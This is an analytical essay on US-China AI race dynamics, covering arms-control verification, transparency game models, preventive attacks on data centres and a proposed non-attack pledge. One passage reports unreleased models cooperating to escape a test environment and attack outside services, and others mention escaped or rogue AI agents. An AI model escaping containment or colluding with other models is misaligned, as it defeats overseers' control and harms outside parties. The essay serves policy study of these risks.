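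Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections exposed only cheating, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They use this result to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

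Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived and question the office that organised his protection, because the same office had hidden weapons programmes. High-level American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. The United States or China could make the same mistake if the other refused to open a data centre to inspectors purely out of fear of sabotage.

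The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The final arrangement allowed access to a production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Baker and colleagues want a similar device for AI, one that confirms what kind of work the chips are doing and keeps everything else confidential. The two sides could also use a neutral inspection body, although Coe and Vaynman warn that this helps only if each side believes the other has not infiltrated it.

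How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. An American data centre that serves ordinary customers holds fewer military secrets than one on an army base, so *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. That separation might make inspections tolerable, but it would also reveal to an attacker which buildings matter most to the AI race.

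### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Jane Vaynman, who wrote the arms control study with Andrew Coe, doubts that separation is realistic for AI. She and Tristan Volpe compared weapons technologies from the past 150 years by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

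Inspectors who visit a nuclear reactor learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft, since nuclear energy is a separate industry. But inspectors who examined a leading AI model closely enough to rule out military use might see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the harm to security from such access would always outweigh the benefits of restraint, so they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

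Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion is too strong if openness only has to calm a rival about the race. Beijing could learn a good deal about whether a laboratory was building superintelligence from how much computing it did and what kind of work the computing was for. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that is supposed to report both without exposing the model. But that equipment is unfinished, so Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion holds for now.

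One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware or separate networks, and audit one another. States outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to obtain advanced military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets, as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year. Governments have made military and civilian technology distinguishable before. American and Soviet missiles and space rockets started out alike, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground.

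The cartel might make weapons easier to count, but it would do little to show how close a civilian laboratory was to superintelligence. It would also be of limited use after an accident. If an AI agent entered a Chinese air-defence network, a missing watermark would suggest a civilian accident, but a government planning an attack could leave the watermark off.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel would work only if the first country to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage over its rivals, cheating brings only small or brief gains, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. Governments under strong racing pressure would doubt that the first two conditions hold, so the cartel would have to be in place well before that pressure builds.

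### When knowing the score makes the race more dangerous

Even without any attack, openness can change how carefully competitors work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple game. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms everyone equally.

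A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the gap between them. It gives up when the extra risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of winning. Working this through, the most safety that the leader can afford is

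**safety = lead / e**

up to a maximum of 1. A small lead therefore forces the leader to take large risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the result is different:

**safety = capability / (1 + e)**

A capable team now assumes that it is probably ahead and can therefore be careful. The table applies both formulas with e set to 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
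|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

Two strong teams that discover they are almost level race recklessly, while a middling team that discovers it is far ahead can slow down. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capabilities and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. If the teams do not know even their own capabilities, the chance falls to zero, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help.

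The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" says that more information means more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues explain in the text that this is not always true. In their model, when the enmity between two teams (e) is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. Less hostile rivals can sometimes benefit from openness even when risk-taking matters more than skill.

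The assumption that the higher score always wins has a large effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a contest in which luck also matters. A parameter called decisiveness controls how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6, and 99 per cent at 50.

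In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. At low decisiveness, luck matters a great deal and even closely matched competitors gain little by cutting corners, but they gain a lot at high decisiveness, when a tiny lead settles the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers know what they have to do and expect quick results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress far more accurately, and the race became faster and more secret. AI could follow the same path if automated researchers made progress rapid and predictable. Information that had been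 harmless a few years earlier could then prompt a rival to speed up.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the United States, unable to check, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Yet it built more than 1,000 by 1965, and the Cuban crisis came in 1962, after the Americans discovered their lead. Better information evidently did not end the race or the danger, which also counts against Kreps's reading of those years. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik fits the model better, because a close rival's public success led the United States to hurry.

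Both models concern an accident in AI development rather than a war. They are relevant to war because such an accident could start one, but neither includes the possibility that the side falling behind will attack.

### What openness does to the decision to attack

In the earlier example of a deliberate attack, if openness lowers q, the rival's perceived chance of winning, from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected gain from attacking falls from 27 to 15. That is below the cost of 20, so the state does not attack. But if openness also exposes targets and raises s, the attack's chance of success, from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected gain is 25 and the state attacks.

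With q at 0.5, the rival can safely raise s to 0.4 at most. Mueller describes the same conflict in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warning that transparency may reduce suspicion but also tends to make a rival better at attacking.

Openness would be risky even if it exposed no targets. Suppose Beijing puts q at 0.5 because it thinks the United States is equally likely to be far ahead, with q at 0.9, or well behind, with q at 0.1. With s at 0.3, Beijing does not attack while it remains unsure. If the United States reveals the truth, there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing learns the United States is far ahead and attacks. A government whose beliefs are right on average cannot expect honest information to reassure it every time, because if some possible news would calm it, other possible news must alarm it.

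Telling Beijing the truth looks like a better gamble if it is already frightened. At q = 0.7 its gain from attacking is 21, so it would attack without further information. Telling it the truth would give it a 25 per cent chance of learning that the United States was behind and holding back.

Openness also helps when a government's fears are exaggerated, which is what worries Kreps most. If Chinese officials take AI companies' boasts seriously, accurate test results are more likely to lower q than raise it.

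Early in the race, the truth about the United States' progress might move q only between 0.4 and 0.6. An attack is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.67, so nothing the United States revealed would make one worthwhile. Near the end, one test result could move q from 0.5 to 0.9, which is above the threshold.

### Which facts to share, and when

The safest facts to share are those that reduce fear without helping an attacker. The United States and China could explain how their laboratories confine AI agents, what safety tests they run and how they would detect an escape. This information would make an alert about an accident more believable and would reveal little about which country was ahead. Both governments would have to leave out software flaws that an intruder could use.

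Each country could also publish its total computing capacity in round numbers. Its rival can already estimate this from outside, so publishing it reveals little and may correct an exaggerated guess. The addresses of the largest commercial data centres are almost as safe to share, since satellites can already find them. Details of their floor plans, power connections and security systems are not safe to share, because publishing them would raise s far more than it would lower q. Neither side should reveal model weights or algorithms, because a rival could use them to catch up and inspectors can count chips without them.

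Mazarr wants countries to hide some spare infrastructure so that it can survive an attack, but verification has to rule out hidden data centres. If a secret reserve site were discovered, it would look like the start of an attempt to break away. The two governments could allow each other a small reserve and have a neutral body confirm its size without disclosing where it is. That would work only if neither government could get the locations from the neutral body.

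Sharing results that show how capable an unreleased model is requires particular care. While the race is still undecided, sharing them regularly could prevent the kind of shock that a surprise product launch causes. Later, the same results could reveal a decisive lead or show two close competitors that they would win by being a little less cautious. Sharing forecasts of when a project will finish may be even riskier. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Bas and Coe found that the estimated time left before a rival completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the weapons programme does.

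Washington and Beijing should start by disclosing their safety procedures and total computing capacity now, while American estimates put the lead at months and Chinese estimates also suggest it is small. They should promise to keep publishing a type of information only if they would still be willing to publish it near the end of the race, because a rival would probably interpret a sudden silence as a sign of a breakthrough. If one side already seems ready to attack, the other has less to lose by revealing its progress, but should still keep the weak points of its data centres secret.

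## Would limits on attacks against AI infrastructure hold?

Opening AI projects to a rival is less dangerous if the rival has promised not to attack them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to make that promise, while MAIM depends on threats to attack. In peacetime, governments have considered attacking a rival's rising technology more often than they have done it, so a promise would reinforce existing caution. But such promises have a mixed record. India and Pakistan have kept one for more than three decades, while promises about cyberattacks have been kept much less well.

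### How often states attack a rival's rising technology

No country has gone to war over a rival's AI, so estimates of the danger rest on theory and on the history of older technologies. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, start from theory, asking how large a shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders expect war or intolerable demands even if they don't attack. After working through three scenarios, they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

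They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that AGI could give its owner better weapons and defences, which might lower C, the cost of attacking. If C fell from 20 to 10 in the inequality s × q × L > C, with s at 0.3 and L at 100, the owner would attack when it put the chance of losing its monopoly above 33 per cent, rather than above 67 per cent. A pledge therefore has to restrain the winner of the race as well as the loser.

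Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from the study in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that officials who explain AGI's potential to a president may make an attack more likely, because the odds of an attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military power. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss such claims as science fiction, which would reduce the risk.

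That complacency may not last. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended an exercise in which American officials would work out whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins's headline about striking Chinese data centres referred to this report. The report doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Holding the exercise would not mean deciding to attack, but officials who rehearse an attack will at least take the possibility seriously.

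Nuclear programmes offer the closest historical comparison. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In its statistical analysis, an attack was more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were opposed.

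The United States and China fit this pattern well. They fought each other in Korea, China is authoritarian, and their interests often conflict. In a later survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, every strike on a non-nuclear state hit a country that was not a democracy. On that record, China has more reason to fear an American attack than the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

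Earlier violent conflict evidently makes an attack more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis by Fuhrmann and Kreps in 2020 and got the same estimate for this effect, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This weakens the case for a pledge, since one of its main effects would be to make condemnation more certain. But such fears have influenced some decisions. India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead.

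Bush could give weight to the risk of blowback because the reactor threatened Israel much more than the United States. Condemnation seems to restrain governments that are only moderately afraid, and a pledge would probably do the same.

### Why Israel bombed Iraq but nobody bombed China

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials since 1941, but most took place during wars that had already begun. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The best-known peacetime attacks hit countries much weaker than the attacker.

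| Target | Had nuclear weapons? | Main sites | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | No | One | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | No | One | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Several | Israel and the United States bombed the main sites |
| China, 1963–64 | Not until October 1964 | Several | The United States considered an attack and rejected it |
| China, 1969 | Yes, a few | Several | The Soviet Union considered an attack and did not go ahead |

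Iraq and Syria each had one essential nuclear site, so a single raid could cause a long delay. But Iraq pursued a larger, secret programme after the raid on its site. Iran was a harder target. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that its many facilities made an attack less likely to succeed. Israel and the United States still attacked in June 2025, and eight months later they were at war with Iran again.

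To stop China from getting the bomb, President John F. Kennedy's officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it contained enriched uranium, so a raid on the plutonium sites would have missed the material China used.

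China did not yet have nuclear weapons when the United States decided against attacking its nuclear programme in 1964, so they cannot explain the decision. Fuhrmann attributes it partly to the military risks. China was large and had fought American troops to a stalemate in Korea, and the United States did not know enough about the programme to be sure of stopping it. These reasons would apply at least as strongly to an attack on Chinese AI today.

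Attacking a nuclear-armed rival carries a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half the attacker's cost of 20 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000. If the rival had no nuclear weapons, the cost would be only 10. With s at 0.3 and L at 100, an attack would then be worthwhile once the rival had a 33 per cent chance of winning, rather than 67 per cent.

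This protection is not absolute. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991, though they landed far from it, and Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers. But Iraq and Ukraine were already at war, so they were not choosing between peace and a nuclear risk.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. However, they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. The temptation would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

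The nuclear record therefore probably overstates the danger for most of the window, because most of the targets in it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It may understate the danger at the end of the window. A Chinese bomb in 1964 threatened to make China harder to attack, whereas a government that believes AI can give a rival a decisive advantage fears permanent subjection.

### The India–Pakistan agreement

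India and Pakistan have the best-tested promise of this kind. In December 1985, President Zia ul-Haq of Pakistan and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. But according to Fuhrmann, Gandhi sought a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta in 1986 and 1987. The two countries signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

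The agreement bars each country from encouraging, or taking part directly or indirectly in, any action intended to destroy or damage a nuclear installation in the other. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government tells the other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

The agreement has no inspections, and when the governments first exchanged lists in 1992, each reportedly left out an enrichment plant. Such omissions might have discredited a treaty to limit nuclear weapons, but this agreement was meant only to prevent attacks on the sites, so a government that leaves one out mainly puts its own property at risk.

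The two countries later fought in Kargil in 1999, massed their armies on the border in 2001 and 2002, and bombed each other's territory in 2019, but they kept exchanging lists throughout. In May 2025 they fought their most serious battle in decades, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had also hit the Kirana Hills, which some analysts believe to be a nuclear storage site. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026.

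The May fighting is good evidence that enemies can respect a list of forbidden targets while bombing others. The list may also have made the denial more believable, since India could hardly claim not to know where the declared sites were.

The India-Pakistan agreement is much weaker evidence about an AI race, because India and Pakistan had more reasons to keep their promise than the United States and China would have. By the time the agreement came into force, Pakistan could probably already build a bomb, so a raid on Kahuta would have been too late to stop it. Neither country has since had to choose between breaking the promise and accepting lasting defeat. Bombing a reactor could also spread radiation across the region they share, whereas smoke from a bombed data centre in China would not reach the United States.

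### Promises about cyberattacks

In 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary rules for cyberspace. One was that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its legal obligations and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included attacks on the Ukrainian grid.

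A state could also prepare to damage critical infrastructure and, as long as it had not yet done any damage, argue that it had kept to the wording of the rule. China may already have made such preparations. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis. China denied involvement.

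A narrower agreement was somewhat more successful. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies, but they did not restrict ordinary espionage. The security company FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

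The agreement between Obama and Xi does not explain all of the decline, which began in 2014, more than a year before they reached it. At that time, American prosecutors were charging Chinese officers with hacking and Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces. Obama had also threatened sanctions shortly before the summit. The remaining hackers may have been harder to catch, which would make the decline look larger than it was. In November 2018, after relations had worsened, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement.

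The 2015 agreement probably helped for a while because it covered a specific practice, left out the espionage that neither side would give up, and was backed by a credible threat. It lasted only as long as Beijing cared about American goodwill, and a government that feared losing the AI race would presumably care less about its rival's goodwill.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*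 (2026) reported that the company warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery.

Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's cloud infrastructure. Iran's intent was not obvious at first, since stray weapons and collateral damage had hit several Gulf cities, as AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) noted. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

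Later that month the conflict disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again. According to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, Iran had threatened American and Israeli economic targets, and the Iranian news agency Tasnim had listed possible targets, including Gulf offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The strikes interrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military also uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military has not disclosed whether the damage affected its work. Under the law of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. This test is hard to apply to a data centre because it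 can serve a supermarket and an army from the same room, and an outsider cannot see which programs are running on which machines.

Nuclear power stations have special protection under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. No treaty gives data centres similar protection, and Iran has set a precedent for treating them as targets. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that cloud services depend on buildings at fixed locations, which drones can hit.

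However, the strikes are weak evidence about preventive attack. Iran was retaliating for a war that had already begun, not trying to stop Amazon from building AGI. The strikes are more relevant to a war between the United States and China over something other than AGI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce its government or weaken its armed forces.

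The Gulf strikes also revealed two practical problems for a pledge. First, American companies had put the data centres in countries that did not start the war, so a pledge covering only American and Chinese soil would have left them out. Second, Amazon divides each region into zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. This protects against ordinary accidents, but it did not work well against an enemy who could choose several targets on the same day, and the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

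### What a pledge would have to say

A workable pledge could be almost as short as the one between India and Pakistan. Under it, neither country would destroy, damage or disrupt the other's listed AI sites by any means, or help anyone else do so. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which sites to list and what counts as disruption.

Each government's list could include its largest commercial data centres, the power stations that serve only them, and its chip plants. The government would give the coordinates every year. It could also list sites that its companies own in other countries, if the hosts agreed. Taiwan's chip plants would have to stay off both lists. American companies depend on them, but Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and would not sign a document that treated the plants as foreign property.

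The pledge should protect only the sites on the list. If it protected every AI site, including secret ones, a government could hide a breakaway project and still claim that nobody was allowed to attack it. With a list, a government has to choose between secrecy and protection. That gives each side a mild reason to declare its sites, although a government planning a breakaway would probably choose secrecy.

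**Cyber intrusion and espionage.** The United States and China will not stop spying on each other's AI projects. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A pledge that banned spying would be broken almost immediately, and neither side would then take the rest of it seriously. The pledge should therefore ban changing, deleting or interrupting anything at a listed site, without mentioning reading data.

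The problem Volt Typhoon raised remains, that a hacker who breaks in to read files can often delete them too. The pledge could ban planting software meant to cause damage later. Investigators can sometimes tell the software's purpose from its code, but hackers who use stolen passwords and a system's own tools, as Volt Typhoon often did, leave little code to examine. An engineer who finds such an intruder in a training cluster may not know whether the pledge has been broken until the intruder causes damage.

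A pledge that excluded every data centre with a military customer would leave out many of the most important ones, but one that included them all would require each side to spare computers that helped the other fight. One option is to protect data centres in peacetime even if they have military customers, but in wartime only if they do no military work. The armed forces would then need separate, unlisted data centres, and would probably object because they want the newest commercial models. Deliberate choices, such as the distinct military hardware that Vaynman and Volpe propose, could make the separation easier.

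A peacetime pledge would still cover the most important case here, a surprise attack to stop a rival's AI project. But a government could get around it by starting a small conflict over something else and then claiming that the wartime rules applied. India and Pakistan avoided this problem by making no exception for war. The United States and China could do the same for a short list of sites with no military work, even if they could not agree on other sites.

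**Attribution.** It is harder to tell who caused a cooling system to fail or corrupted a training run than who sent a wave of bombers. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Governments would have the same need after a suspected breach of the limits. The culprit might be the other government, a criminal gang, an escaped agent, or a country such as Russia that hoped to set the two governments against each other.

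The pledge could borrow the rules suggested earlier for the AI incident channel. The victim would report the damage and delay any retaliation until investigators from both countries had compared their records. A guilty government would deny everything, so the procedure would mostly help an innocent government prove its innocence, which might be enough to prevent a war over an accident.

### When the other side looks likely to win

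A pledge is most likely to hold when it covers open attacks on listed commercial sites. Such attacks are expensive, everyone would know who had carried them out, and both governments already have good reasons to avoid them. The pledge adds another reason, because trading partners and allies may punish a country that breaks its word more severely than one that never made the pledge.

This cost shrinks as the race nears its end. A government that expects its rival to dominate the world has less reason to care about its future trade and alliances, since it expects to lose them anyway. Let P be the penalty for breaking the pledge, and suppose that it matters only if the rival does not win. The rival still wins despite an attack with probability (1 − s) × q. A state then gains by attacking if

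**s × q × L > C + P × (1 − (1 − s) × q)**

The table uses the earlier figures of 0.3 for s, 100 for L and 20 for C.

| Penalty for breaking the pledge (P) | The state attacks if the rival's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| No pledge | 67% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 91% |

A penalty of 10 would have ruled out an attack if it kept its full weight. Because it fades, the state still attacks when it thinks its rival has more than an 81 per cent chance of winning. To prevent an attack even when defeat looks certain, the penalty would have to be above 33, which is more than everything else the state would lose by attacking. If an intelligence recursion doubled the loss from defeat to 200, a penalty of 10 would deter the state only until the rival's chance of winning reached 45 per cent.

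Quiet sabotage is harder to prevent. In the earlier example, a cyber intrusion lowered the attacker's payoff by 1 and had a 2 per cent chance of stopping the rival, so it was worthwhile if the attacker's chance of losing the race was above 50 per cent. Suppose a pledge adds a penalty of 10, but investigators identify the attacker only one time in ten. The threshold rises to 67 per cent. If they could identify the attacker half the time, it would rise to 87 per cent, so better attribution would deter more sabotage than stronger wording in the pledge.

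AI may also make sabotage more effective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) explains that cyberattacks have rarely had lasting strategic effects, because attackers struggled to predict the results and assemble enough experts. AI agents could supply much of the expertise. If they raised an intrusion's chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent, and its chance of exposure was 10 per cent, it would be worthwhile if the rival had at least an 18 per cent chance of winning the race, even with the pledge in force.

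The state that already has AGI may be the hardest to restrain. If Burdette and Demelash are right, it is the more likely attacker, and penalties may also deter it least. Sanctions would be less of a deterrent if its economy were growing explosively, and allies would hesitate to punish the most powerful country in the world.

A pledge would be more effective alongside measures that reduce the other terms. As in the earlier example, enough spare sites would deter an attack even without a promise. The leader can also try to reduce L. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that making adversaries more confident that a dominant United States would not trample them may be enough. If American assurances lowered Beijing's expected loss from 100 to 80, a pledge with a penalty of 10 would hold until the American chance of winning reached 97 per cent, compared with 81 per cent without the assurances. But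 Beijing would have to believe them, and it is far harder to check what a future president will do with superintelligence than whether a data centre is still standing.

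## Can these measures be agreed once the race is close?

Most of these measures would be easiest to arrange now, while neither government thinks the race is nearly over. But governments rarely make concessions to avoid a danger that looks distant. Some people therefore expect agreement to come late, once both sides are frightened, while others think fear will have made agreement impossible by then.

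### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

Fear has led rivals to agree on safeguards before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and fear may also have helped the US and China reach an agreement in 2026. In July, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment and attack outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. By mid-September, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed on the AI incident channel less than two weeks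 later.

Pessimists can cite a remark Bessent made the same month, on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank). The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, also doubts that rules would restrain the rivalry. It argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid enforcement, so new rules on AI would mostly bind the United States (NIPP, 2026).

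The hotline is also limited encouragement, because the Soviet Union and the United States signed the agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the missiles had been removed and both countries were intact. If an AI race ends in a decisive victory, there may be no calm period afterwards in which to negotiate.

Agreement depends a lot on what the governments fear. An escaped AI agent gives both a reason to cooperate, because it makes them more afraid of the technology. But news that one country is about to win makes the other more afraid of its rival, which is a reason to hurry or attack.

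### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues weigh these two fears against each other in a simple game. Without knowing the other's choice, each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using what its rival has built.

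If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

By accelerating alone, a country improves its expected payoff, before paying c, by

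**g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)**

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 20. Then g is 12, and one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 70 | 38 |
| Country accelerates | 62 | 50 |

If both countries are holding back, neither wants to change, because accelerating would lower its payoff from 70 to 62. But if both are accelerating, neither wants to slow down alone, because it would still bear the shared cost and would be less likely to come first. Both situations are stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least g/c (here 60 per cent) likely to do the same.

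Suppose the race is nearly over and haste matters more, so x falls to 0.1. This raises g to 24, above c, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 50 instead of the 70 they would get if both showed restraint. If an accident then led them to believe that c was really 40, restraint would again be possible, provided each was at least 60 per cent confident that the other would show it too.

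Fear of the rival therefore raises g, and fear of the technology raises c. People who expect a late agreement are assuming that c will grow faster than g. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, that can be true only if c is already larger than g, and nobody has measured either.

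### What changes as AGI gets closer

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues say that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but by their formula this is true only if g is larger than c.

If c is larger, a distant AGI can make restraint harder. In the first example, a country that accelerates alone loses 8 when AGI arrives. Suppose it also gains an extra 1 from better products in each earlier round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the country can expect nine of these earlier rounds, so accelerating is worthwhile. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can expect only one, so holding back is better. The optimists are right about this case, because restraint becomes possible only when AGI is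 near.

In the more dangerous case, where g is 24 and c is 20, restraint depends on the threat of a response. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, but if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other country notices. The table extends RAND's calculation to allow for slow detection, and assumes that returns before AGI are the same at either pace. Cheating is worthwhile if the expected gain is above 20.

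| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Expected gain if the rival notices after one round | Expected gain if the rival notices after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 21 |
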